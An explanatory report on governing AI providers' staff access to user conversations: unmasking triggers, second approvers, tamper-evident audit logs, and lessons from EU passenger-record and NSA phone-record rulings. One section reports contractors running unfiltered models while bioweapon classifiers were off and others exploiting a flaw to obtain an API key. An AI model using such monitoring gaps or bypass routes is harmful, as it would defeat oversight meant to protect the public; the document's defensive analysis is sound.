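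Twitter failed to limit access by role, so both men could see customers' contact details that neither needed for his job. The problem apparently continued after the case. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, told US senators in September 2022 that the company still kept poor logs and that nobody was noticing thousands of failed attempts a week to get into its internal systems.

ByteDance's case was different because the people who accessed the data were investigators. In December 2022 the company admitted that members of its internal audit team had obtained the IP addresses of journalists who used TikTok, including reporters from Forbes and the *Financial Times*. The team compared them with the locations of ByteDance employees to find out who had leaked documents. It didn't find the leakers, and ByteDance fired four people over the incident.

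Limiting access to investigators would not have prevented this. ByteDance lacked a rule allowing access only in response to misuse of the service, and an approver outside the team who could enforce it. An approver who didn't answer to the audit team's managers might have asked which rule the journalists were supposed to have broken. They had broken none of TikTok's rules, so the request should have been refused.

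### One request from start to finish

Suppose an AI provider is looking for distillers among accounts that all send the same essay-grading template. One account, R3M8, has sent it 9,000 times and shares a payment card with forty others. Another, K7Q2, belongs to Lena Brandt. The investigator sees only the codes. The provider's written trigger for unmasking an account requires two different kinds of evidence. A request to unmask R3M8 could go like this:

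1. **Role.** The tool checks that the person is a trained investigator assigned to distillation cases. A server engineer can't even fill in the form.
2. **Purpose.** The investigator picks a purpose from a fixed list and writes down which decision depends on knowing the account holder's identity. If the answer is only "whether to suspend the account", the provider can suspend R3M8 without unmasking it.
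3. **Trigger.** Software attaches the evidence, here the repeated template and the shared card, along with the version of the rule that found it. The investigator can't type this part in.
4. **Second approver.** Someone from another team, with a different manager, reads the request and approves or refuses it.
5. **Limited access.** The tool shows R3M8's registration details and the flagged conversations for four hours, on a machine that blocks copying. To read anything else, or to open one of the other forty accounts, the investigator has to make a new request.
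6. **Closure.** The investigator records whether the account was misusing the service. Access ends, and software compares what the investigator opened with what the approver allowed.

The investigator then requests access to account K7Q2. That account has also sent the template, but it shares no payment card, so the tool blocks the request at step 3 and nobody learns Lena's name. Cryptographic locks can enforce the same step without relying on the tool.

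The four-hour limit matters because open-ended access lets staff who had a good reason to look at an account get into the habit of looking. Narrow access also helps reviewers by reducing their exposure to distressing content, which Tamkin and colleagues list among the reasons to avoid having people read conversations.

The second approver is usually the weakest of these controls. An approver with sixty requests to get through will start approving them without checking them, particularly when most are reasonable. Approvals can also be forged. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest for about a year. The approver therefore has to sign from their own login, and the tool has to verify the signature before it gives access.

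### Separating rule-writers from investigators

Someone who can both write detection rules and unmask accounts can find a particular person without breaking any policy. For example, they could write a rule that flags accounts asking about both Year 9 history and resigning mid-year. Lena's account would match the rule, and an approver who saw only the match might approve unmasking her.

Investigators know best how abusers behave, so they should be able to suggest rules. Someone else should write the rules, and a third person should approve them after seeing how many past accounts each would have flagged. The approver should question any rule that matches only one account in 10 million. If a small provider doesn't have enough staff for all these roles, a lawyer or privacy officer could approve both rules and unmaskings.

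If a user seems to be describing an attack planned for tonight, the provider can't wait for an approver to become available. For such emergencies, many organisations allow "break-glass" access, a term that comes from the glass cover on a fire alarm. The investigator opens the account at once, the tool immediately alerts the approver and a manager in another department, and access ends after an hour. Someone outside the investigator's team reviews the decision the next working day.

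The provider should review every emergency access, because this is the easiest way around the approver and a sample would leave most cases unchecked. If the reviewer finds that the danger wasn't urgent, the investigator should temporarily lose emergency rights. If a third of the times staff open an account are emergencies, they have probably started using emergency access to save time.

### What AI providers have published about their reviewers

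Anthropic has published the most specific rules, but they apply only to the business conversations it stores for its most capable models. In addition to using approved reviewers and logging every access, Anthropic offers eligible organisations "access transparency audit logs", which presumably show a customer when staff opened its data. This is a strong control because customers have good reason to check the logs. According to the same page, the policy does not affect people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, so it gives them no assurance that the same log covers their conversations.

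OpenAI has told business customers that it gives access only to authorised employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance, and to outside contractors who review content only for abuse. Contractors make role limits harder to enforce, because another company hires them and may check their backgrounds less carefully. Neither company's description covers how many accounts reviewers open, how often an approver refuses, or whether there is a second approver.

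### What each audit record should contain

An audit trail is useful only if someone who wasn't there can work out from it whether an access was justified. The record of the R3M8 request might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Investigator 14, distillation team | Whether the role allowed it |
| Account | R3M8 | Whether the same account keeps coming up |
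| Purpose | Trace the network's operator | Whether the name was needed |
| Trigger | Rule 31, version 6: two kinds of evidence | Whether the rule was in force that day |
| Evidence | 9,000 template matches; card shared by 41 accounts | Whether the evidence met the threshold |
| Decision | Investigator 27 approved after 11 minutes | Whether approvers read what they approve |
| Opened | Registration details; 12 flagged conversations | Whether access stayed within the approval |
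| Outcome | Misuse confirmed; account banned | How often unmasking finds an abuser |

The log should also include failed requests. An investigator might be refused access to account K7Q2 five times, giving a different purpose each time, and succeed on the sixth. A log of only successful requests would show one normal-looking entry. Searches that return nothing should be logged too, because searching for a former partner's email address is misuse even if no account is found.

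Each change to a threshold needs its own record, showing the old and new values, who made the change, who agreed to it and how many more accounts would qualify. In the earlier example of 10 million innocent accounts, lowering the threshold from three flags in four weeks to two would raise the number open to examination from about 11,500 to about 175,000. Every later access would comply with the new rule, so an auditor who looked only at individual cases would find nothing wrong.

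The log lists people under suspicion, many of them innocent, so it should use codes instead of names and leave out the text of conversations. It also has to be kept longer than the conversations and include the scores and counts behind each decision. Otherwise, an auditor who arrives in month six, after the provider has deleted the conversations, can't judge those decisions.

### A log that shows tampering

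Someone who abuses their access may also try to edit the log. The usual protection is a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number called a hash. A small change to the text gives a completely different hash. In a hash chain, software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so changing an entry changes its hash and every later one.

This example chains three entries with a toy hash that is easy to compute by hand. Each entry becomes a three-digit code made of the reviewer's number and the number of accounts opened. Each hash is the last three digits of the sum of the code and 7 times the previous hash. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses zero.

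| Entry | Code | Original hash | Hash after someone alters entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reviewer 14 opened 1 account | 141 | 141 | 141 |
| 2. Reviewer 27 opened 3 accounts | 273 | 260 | 258 |
| 3. Reviewer 14 opened 2 accounts | 142 | 962 | 948 |

Reviewer 27 changes entry 2 to show one account instead of three, so the entry's code becomes 271. This changes the hash of entry 2 and also the hash of entry 3, which nobody edited. An auditor who wrote down 962 last week and now gets 948 knows that someone has altered the log.

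Tampering is easy to hide in the toy version. If reviewer 27 also changed the code of entry 3 to 156, the last hash would be 962 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

A stronger hash function doesn't stop an administrator who controls the whole log from recalculating every hash after the edit. The protection comes from the auditor's copy of the 962, so the provider has to send the latest hash somewhere its own staff can't reach, preferably every hour. Anyone with enough control can still rewrite the entries added since the last copy. Anthropic describes its access log as tamper-proof, but hashes only make tampering detectable.

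Checking a chain is slow when the log is long. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain of a million, an auditor may have to process hundreds of thousands of others. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs:

1. Software hashes each entry.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many.
3. It repeats this until one hash is left, the root, which the provider publishes.

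In a log of eight entries, an auditor can check entry 3 by recalculating the root from it and three other hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 2²⁰ entries, about a million, needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similarly short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged. Web browsers have relied on such trees for years to check the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

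The short proof also lets a provider disclose a single entry to the person it concerns. If a provider tells Lena that a reviewer opened her account, it can give her that entry and 20 hashes, and she can confirm that the entry is in the published log without seeing anyone else's. The software should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise anyone who knew the format could hash guesses such as "Reviewer 14 opened K7Q2" until one matched.

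### Public accountability for secret decisions

An auditor can read the log in confidence, but publishing it would warn suspects and expose innocent people. US courts face the same problem with orders that require technology companies to hand over customers' data. Judges often seal the orders and forbid the companies to tell the customer. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, has pointed out that courts forget many sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent, and has proposed a public cover sheet for each one. Some of the few public figures come from companies' voluntary reports. Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, affecting 57,392 accounts.

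Frankle and colleagues designed a system that reveals more about whether everyone followed the rules and nothing about the suspect. Judges, police and companies post entries to a public ledger that can only grow, using three cryptographic tools:

- A commitment is, in its simplest form, a hash of a document plus a random number. A judge who posts one shows that an order exists without revealing its contents. When the seal expires, the judge can release the order and the random number, and anyone can check that they match.
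- A zero-knowledge argument proves a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. A company can use one to show that its response covers what the judge ordered, without showing either.
- Multi-party computation lets many courts calculate a total without any of them revealing its own figure.

The last one is easy to do by hand. Suppose three courts issued 4, 7 and 2 orders. Each court splits its count into three random parts that add up to that count, ignoring hundreds, then keeps one part and gives one to each of the other courts.

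| | Part held by court A | Part held by court B | Part held by court C | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 61 | 25 | 18 | 4 |
| Court B | 12 | 90 | 5 | 7 |
| Court C | 40 | 33 | 29 | 2 |
| Published total | 13 | 48 | 52 | 13 |

Each court adds up the parts it holds and publishes the result. The three results add up to 113, which leaves 13, the correct total, and no court has learned another's count. The roughly 900 US federal judges can't all stay online for the calculation, so Frankle and colleagues arranged it in a hierarchy like that of the courts. Their version can answer more complicated questions, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times.

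An AI provider could use most of this. The approver would post a cryptographic commitment to each approval. The access tool would post one for each account it opened, with a cryptographic argument that the approval covered that account and that the evidence met the threshold. Outsiders would learn how many accounts staff had opened and that each had been approved.

In the courts' version, judges, police and technology companies are separate institutions, so a false entry by one may conflict with an honest entry by another. A provider's investigator, approver and toolmaker all work for the same company, so they could make three false entries that agree. Requiring an outsider's signature on some approvals, such as a court's where the law requires it, would make that harder.

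### A false reason in a perfect log

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make log entries match real events. Their system encourages participants to log honestly and report dishonest entries, but they assume in most of their analysis that the entries are correct.

Suppose an investigator wants to read a former partner's conversations. The partner has been using the chatbot to write a CV, and Anthropic's classifiers have wrongly flagged CVs before, so the account may already have flags. The investigator selects "suspected fraud" and the software attaches those flags. The approver sees a normal case and agrees. Every field in the record is accurate except the purpose, and the hash chain will preserve that false reason for years.

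The best remedy for improper access is to have a second person recheck closed cases. If an investigator makes one improper request a month and an auditor rechecks a random 5% of cases, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those requests in a year is about 46%. Rechecking 20% raises the chance to 93%. The auditor may not recognise an improper request in the sample, so they also need to compare investigators with one another. An investigator whose cases turn out innocent twice as often as everyone else's may be careless, or may be choosing accounts for another reason.

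### Monitoring that never ran

Logs are also incomplete when the system that should write to them is off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, gives a recent example. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers.

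According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 contractors had access to Anthropic's models without the bioweapon filters and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even the less sophisticated weapon-makers it worries about. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

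A setting meant only for internal use caused the gap by turning off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". An auditor checking the log during those eleven months would have found no suspicious entries from the contractors, whether or not any of them had asked about a pathogen.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could check afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent in the affected period, which produced this breakdown:

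| Transcripts that Claude marked as high risk | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | The published account gives no figure |
| From contractors paid to try to make the model misbehave | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| From other contractors | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

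That is reassuring about the 62, but the sample of 30 is weaker evidence. Even if none of the 30 involved misuse, up to about one in ten of the 378 could have, or more than 30 transcripts. The 378 are also the hardest to judge, because a contractor paid to ask dangerous questions looks the same as one who wants the answers. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a job of this kind would have given them access.

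Anthropic's main conclusion was that it probably has other, similar gaps it doesn't know about. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, agrees and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and happen at a very large scale. Anthropic's report also disclosed that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Claude's training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed. In both cases the fault raised no alerts, and people took this as a sign that nothing was wrong.

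If the provider had compared the number of exchanges received with the number checked for every route into its models, someone would have noticed the contractor gap within a day. The platforms handled an average of about 400,000 exchanges a day, and the classifiers checked none of them. Better access controls would not have caught the gap, because nobody looked at anything improperly. Planted test conversations would also work if testers sent them through every route, including those that staff assume are safe.

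Exemptions from monitoring should be handled like unmaskings, with a named requester, a second approver and an expiry date. The contractors' exemption probably lasted so long because nobody had to renew it.

A second incident on the same platforms shows a different gap in detection. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, without its biological classifiers. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip. The later log review that thezvi mentions could establish what the contractors had done only after Anthropic had been told where to look.

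### What an outside auditor should count

Providers already publish some totals. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matches with known images, 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones, and 193 concerned matters such as grooming or trafficking. The three categories add up to 14,825, so an auditor would ask about the other 254. Such totals cover what left the company. To judge how staff used their access, an auditor needs counts from inside it:

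| Count | What would worry an auditor |
|---|---|
| Accounts opened, and how many proved innocent, for each trigger | A trigger that mostly finds innocent people |
| Accounts opened without a matching approval | Anything above zero |
| Requests refused, for each approver | An approver who has never refused one |
| Emergency openings, and how many someone reviewed on time | A rising share, or a backlog of reviews |
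| Requests and innocent findings for each investigator | One person far from the average |
| Changes to rules and thresholds | Changes that no second person approved |
| Exchanges received and exchanges checked, for each route | A route with traffic and no checks |
| Planted abuse cases sent and found | A fall after a software update |

The auditor shouldn't take the second count from the access log, because a reviewer who got around the tool wouldn't appear there either. The storage system keeps its own record of every file it opens, and the auditor can compare that record with the log.

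How many of these counts an auditor can make depends on its contract. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports but had not done so when the August report came out. METR reviewed the report's section on whether the models themselves might cause harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version and that the company could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, METR changed none of its conclusions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

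Reviewers on those terms can test a company's reasoning, but they can't find a platform that the company has forgotten. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so an auditor who started from that report would have missed them too. The count of exchanges has to come from a source that monitoring settings can't affect, such as records of how much computing each route used.

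## What have lawmakers and courts required before someone is identified from bulk data?

The European Union and the United States have let officials search the records of millions of people under no suspicion, provided the officials met a written test before singling anyone out. The EU does this with airline bookings, and the US did it with telephone calls. Courts and official reviewers have examined both programmes and published their findings, so there is better evidence about these escalation rules than about any AI provider's.

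### Airline bookings in the EU

Under *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), airlines send their booking records to a national passenger information unit, usually run by the police. A record, known as a passenger name record or PNR, includes the traveller's name, contact details, means of payment, route and baggage, along with any remarks the travel agent typed in. The unit's software checks each record in two ways:

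1. It compares the record with databases, such as lists of wanted people and stolen passports.
2. It compares the record with criteria that officials set in advance. An invented example is a one-way ticket, bought in cash the day before, on a roundabout route with no luggage.

An officer must review each match by hand before the unit may pass the passenger's details to the police or customs.

Suppose Lena Brandt flies home from Istanbul and has the same name as a wanted fraudster. Bookings often lack a date of birth, so the software reports a match. An officer compares the two people's passport details and drops the case. The officer's unit may keep a note of the mistake for as long as it keeps the booking, so that Lena isn't flagged again on her next trip. AI providers could copy this rule, since their classifiers also tend to flag the same innocent people repeatedly.

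Human review removed most of the matches. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) reports that software picked out 0.59% of the passengers whose data was collected in 2019, and that passenger information units passed the details of 0.11% of passengers to another authority. The EU's Court of Justice later noted that at least five in six of the people matched against databases in 2018 and 2019 were false positives.

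Those figures show that review protected many innocent travellers, but not that the remaining 1,100 were criminals. An officer can rule out a mistaken name match by comparing dates of birth, but has no similar check for a passenger who merely fits the criteria. In that case the officer has to judge whether the trip looks suspicious, already knowing that a program flagged it.

After six months the unit masks details that directly identify the passenger, including the name, address, payment information and frequent-flyer data. The route and dates stay visible. The directive allows the unit to keep this pseudonymised record until five years after the flight. To see the full record again, an authority must make a reasoned request about a specific case, and a judge or another competent national authority must approve it. The unit must also inform its data protection officer, who has access to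 all the data it processes and must review the disclosure afterwards.

### The 2022 ruling on passenger records

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive, but only by reading it much more narrowly than its text suggests. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), says that respect for fundamental rights limits the directive's powers to what is strictly necessary.

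| Rule | The directive's text | The court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Databases to search | Any that are relevant to terrorism and serious crime | Those listing people or objects that the authorities are looking for |
| Approval for later disclosure | A judge or competent national authority, once six months have passed | A court or independent body, from the start, except in urgent cases |
| Keeping records | Five years for everyone | Six months, unless evidence links the passenger to terrorism or serious crime |
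| Flights within the EU | All, if a country chooses | All only under a real terrorist threat, otherwise selected routes |

The third row matters most for pseudonym tiers. The court required governments to delete the records of passengers with no link to crime, even though those records already had the names masked. A record that someone can unmask remains a risk for as long as it exists, however good the rules on unmasking are.

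The court also excluded self-learning systems, which can change the criteria, or how much each one counts, without human review. It did so partly because the directive calls for "pre-determined" criteria and partly because such systems can be opaque. If nobody can tell why a program picked out a passenger, the officer can't properly review the match and the passenger can't properly challenge it.

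A typical misuse classifier would pass part of this test and probably fail the rest. Engineers train it, test it and release a fixed version, so a person can approve every change. But the basis for its scores is spread over millions of numbers, so a reviewer who sees only a high score can't tell why the account was flagged, which was the court's concern. The court accepted the drawbacks of fixed, readable criteria, which smugglers can learn and which might be less accurate than a learning system.

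The court also ruled that passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work well enough to decide whether to sue, though officials need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. The same arrangement would suit an AI provider's confidential thresholds.

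Belgium had let its passenger information unit approve its own requests to unmask older records. The court rejected this because the approver has to be independent of the authority that wants the data. By that standard, a second approver from another team in the same company would not count as independent either.

Governments have been slow to apply the ruling. Nearly three years later, the EDPB's *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025) urged them to change their laws and said much remained to be done. The directive itself required human review, which was working in 2019, but independent approval and early deletion depended on each country changing its own rules.

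### The NSA's telephone records

The US programme relied mainly on a strict trigger. From 2006, a secret court that supervises intelligence gathering ordered telephone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of their customers' calls. The records listed which number called which, when and for how long, but not names or what was said. Each phone number in effect stood in for its owner's name, but the government could easily find out whose it was.

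NSA analysts could search the agency's bulk phone records only by starting from a number for which there was "reasonable articulable suspicion" of a link to a terrorist organisation. They had to state specific facts supporting the suspicion, and one of 22 designated NSA officials had to agree. If the number appeared to belong to an American, the agency's lawyers also checked that the suspicion didn't rest only on activity the constitution protects, such as giving a speech. In 2012, the NSA used about 300 starting numbers to search a database covering much of the country.

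The searches reached more people than that small figure suggests. Analysts used contact chaining, which means collecting the records of everyone in contact with the starting number, then of everyone in contact with those people. If each person has 100 contacts, the first step reaches 100 people and the second up to 10,000 (100 × 100). The number is lower when people share contacts, as friends and colleagues do. Until 2014 the NSA could take a third step.

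| Step | People reached if each has 75 contacts | People reached if each has 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 100 |
| Second | 5,625 | 10,000 |
| Third | 421,875 | 1,000,000 |

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency that reviewed the programme, calculated that searches extending three steps from 300 starting numbers would cover more than 120 million telephone numbers if each number had 75 contacts. The NSA stored its search results in a separate database, the corporate store, which analysts could search without any suspicion of terrorism. The suspicion requirement therefore stopped protecting a person once someone within three steps of them came under suspicion.

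Chains can also link people whose only connection is that they called the same number. Two strangers who ring the same taxi firm are two steps apart. The NSA removed some very busy numbers for this reason, but a doctor's surgery might get too few calls to be excluded. On a chatbot, a shared internet address can create the same kind of link. If one distiller works from a university, a chain through the university's address could take in thousands of students. Requiring separate evidence and a separate request for each linked account, as in the earlier example of R3M8, would stop the chain at the first step, but the NSA had no such rule.

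### How the suspicion rule failed, and what replaced it

The NSA also broke the rule it did have. In January 2009 the government told the court that NSA software had been comparing each day's incoming records with an "alert list" of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the suspicion standard. NSA staff had believed that the standard applied only to the stored archive, not to records as they arrived. The government had repeatedly misdescribed the list to the court, and the review that followed found that nobody at the agency fully understood the whole system.

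Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March 2009 that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". For about six months, the court had to approve each starting number, except in emergencies. The NSA also added software that blocked searches from unapproved numbers. The software was a better protection than the written rule because it didn't depend on analysts interpreting the rule correctly. The oversight board later found no evidence that officials had acted in bad faith. The errors had gone on for almost three years, and the judges couldn't find them by reading the agency's own reports.

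In findings published in January 2014, the board concluded by three votes to two that Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law the government relied on, did not authorise the programme. The board wrote in its first recommendation that the programme "lacks a viable legal foundation", as quoted by EFF (2014), a digital rights group that was fighting the programme in court. All five members agreed that the programme had not proved useful in identifying unknown terrorists or plots, according to EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014). The board found only one case in seven years in which the programme had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. It thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

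The board also wrote that calling records, even without names or content, "can reveal highly sensitive personal information" when agencies collect them in bulk and analyse them with powerful tools. For example, a record of a call to a suicide hotline or a cancer clinic reveals a lot about the caller, even if the conversation isn't recorded.

In 2014 President Obama limited the chain of calls traced from a starting number to two steps and had the court approve the starting numbers. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the bulk collection, and Congress ended it. Under the new law, the telephone companies kept the records and handed over only the chains that a judge had approved. The number of targets fell from about 300 in 2012 to 42 in 2016 and 11 in 2018. The need for a judge's approval probably explains part of the drop, though terrorists were also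 moving to messaging apps.

But the number of call records the government received rose from about 151 million in 2016 to 434 million in 2018. These figures count calls, including duplicates, rather than people, but the 2018 total still averages almost 40 million records per target. Independent approval limited how many chains began, but nothing limited how many records each chain could bring in. A service that writes a trigger for linked accounts should therefore cap how many accounts one approval can open.

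Leaving the records with the companies caused a different problem. In 2018 the NSA announced that some companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It couldn't separate them from the rest, so it deleted all the call records it had collected under the new law. The agency stopped the programme by early 2019, and the legal authority for the programme expired in March 2020. The oversight board calculated that the programme had cost about $100 million since 2015 and had twice produced information the FBI didn't already have.

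### What the GDPR means by pseudonymised

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and most public bodies, and it sets conditions for a code such as K7Q2 to count as a pseudonym. Under the definition that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) quotes, nobody must be able to attribute the data to a particular person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect with technical and organisational measures. If an AI provider's investigators can look up K7Q2 in a customer table from their own screens, the code isn't a pseudonym, and the provider can't claim the legal benefits of pseudonymisation.

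The board's draft guidelines of January 2025 describe a "pseudonymisation domain", a group of people who work only with coded data and have no access to the key. According to *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Stibbe, the domain can lie inside a single organisation. The summary also lists the safeguards the guidelines suggest, such as limiting how fast anyone can turn codes back into names and logging each reversal. The domain arrangement is close to the pseudonym tier, with the investigators inside the domain and the key-holders outside.

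Lewis Silkin's *Pseudonymisation* (2025) points out that the guidelines treat an unauthorised reversal of pseudonymisation as a personal data breach. If an investigator looks up Lena's name out of curiosity, that is a breach even if the investigator tells no one. The provider has to report it to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless it is unlikely to put her at risk. A log of every unmasking would therefore also let the provider detect breaches it may have to report.

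Pseudonymisation has two main legal benefits. It can make it easier to rely on "legitimate interests", the legal ground that lets an organisation process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people. It can also help justify using data for a new purpose. A provider that searches pseudonymised conversations for distillers has a stronger case than one that searches conversations with names attached, but it must still justify the search.

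### Coded data in someone else's hands

In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided whether coded data is still personal data for a recipient who doesn't have the key. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose from the rescue of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each name with a code that only the Board could reverse. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained to the EU's data protection supervisor, because the privacy notice hadn't said that Deloitte might receive their data.

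Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* quotes the court as saying that pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for every person. The data could be anonymous to Deloitte if it had no realistic way of finding out who wrote a comment. But the data remained personal for the resolution board, which held the key. The board's duty to inform people applied when it collected the comments, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient even if Deloitte couldn't identify the commenters.

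The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines of July 2026 apply the ruling strictly. A contractor who processes data on a company's behalf must judge whether the data are personal from the company's perspective. If an AI provider hires an outside firm to review K7Q2's records, those records are personal data for the firm too, even though it never sees the key. A contract that forbids the firm to unmask anyone doesn't change this. It can support technical protections but can't replace them, since the parties can revise or ignore it.

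The guidelines also say that identifying someone means telling them apart from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. In one example, an advertising company receives codes for website visitors and uses them to choose which adverts each visitor sees, so the visitors are identifiable to that company. By the same reasoning, an analyst who can suspend account K7Q2 has identified its holder in the legal sense without knowing that she is Lena Brandt.

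Even the pattern tier may fall under the law, because the guidelines note that some techniques can recover information about one person from figures about a group. The tiers then look roughly like this:

| Tier | For the provider that keeps the key | For an independent recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern tier | Anonymous only if nobody can realistically pick out a person; personal if staff can trace a group to its accounts | Anonymous if the recipient can't pick anyone out or pass the data to someone who can |
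| Pseudonym tier | Personal | Depends on what the recipient can find out |
| Account tier | Personal | Personal |
| Outside disclosure | Personal | Personal, with its own legal duties |

Clio's research version might qualify as anonymous under the first row, although the planted-conversation attacks make that harder to argue. The safety version wouldn't.

None of the recent proposals had changed the GDPR by December 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states rejected the change in their October 2026 position, which keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. Negotiations on the final text can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position. The European Data Protection Board's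 guidelines were also unsettled. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, the board was still working on its 2025 pseudonymisation guidelines in February 2026, and public comments on the anonymisation draft closed only on 30 October.

### A company that keeps the key

A provider that can link the code K7Q2 to Lena has to treat everything filed under it as her personal data. The provider needs a legal ground for monitoring her, and it has to describe the monitoring and the recipients of the data in its privacy notice. Lena can ask for a copy of what the provider holds, which could include the flags on her account. The provider may be able to withhold details that would help abusers, but it can't refuse her request on the ground that the records are anonymous.

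The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone when they significantly affect someone. If software suspends account K7Q2 and Lena depends on it for her work, she may have a right to have a person reconsider the decision. That person could review the disputed records under the code K7Q2 without learning her name.

If the provider destroyed the key, details in the records could still identify Lena, and the provider could no longer trace a distiller or report a crime. Regularly deleting the records is more practical, and the passenger records ruling supports it, since the court preferred deletion to masking for people with no link to crime.

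### Where a company differs from a state

The rules on passenger records bind governments, not companies that monitor their own customers. No equivalent law makes an AI provider get a judge's approval before it identifies an account for its own investigation, and the ban on self-learning criteria doesn't cover its classifiers. The usual justification for this difference is that states have more power. A government can force airlines to hand over data, travellers can avoid the system only by not flying, and a match can end in arrest. A chatbot user can leave, and usually the worst a provider can do alone is close the account.

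This argument is weaker than it sounds. Neither state programme collected what people said, whereas an AI provider holds whole conversations, some about things users have told nobody else. Users also can't easily leave a service that their employer or school has chosen. And a provider can pass what it finds to the police, so a search that began without a judge's approval can lead to a police visit.

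The distinction between company and state also breaks down when a law orders the company to search. Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023) considers what the passenger ruling means for detecting child abuse material. If a government requires every provider to scan messages, the provider is searching on the state's behalf, and there is a good case for applying the limits that would bind the state.

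A provider can set a stricter trigger for unmasking people than the state programmes had, because it needs their identities for fewer purposes. Police can't stop a suspected passenger without finding out who the passenger is, but a provider can act against K7Q2 under its code and needs the identity only for purposes such as tracing a network or reporting a crime.

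## What should happen once an account is identified?

Often, the service should take no action against the account. When reviewers find an innocent explanation, they should close the case and note the reason, as the EU's passenger information units may do. When they confirm misuse, the response should depend on how serious it is, whether the person has done it before, and how easily the service could undo a mistake, since it can quickly lift a suspension but can't reverse a police visit.

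### Matching the response to the evidence

| Response | Further evidence it should need |
|---|---|
| Close the case | None, but a reviewer notes the reason |
| Warn the user | One apparent breach, even if it may be a misunderstanding |
| Suspend for a fixed time | A repeat after a warning, or harm that would continue while reviewers look |
| Remove the account | Serious or repeated misuse that a person has confirmed |
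| Remove linked accounts | Evidence about each account, either of misuse or of the same owner |
| Tell other companies | Confirmed misuse that is likely to move to their services |
| Tell the police | A legal duty to report, or a credible threat of serious harm |

For minor misuse, software can warn the user or briefly suspend the account without revealing the user's identity. Severe misuse can justify skipping these steps. For example, uploading a known image of child abuse should lead to more than a warning.

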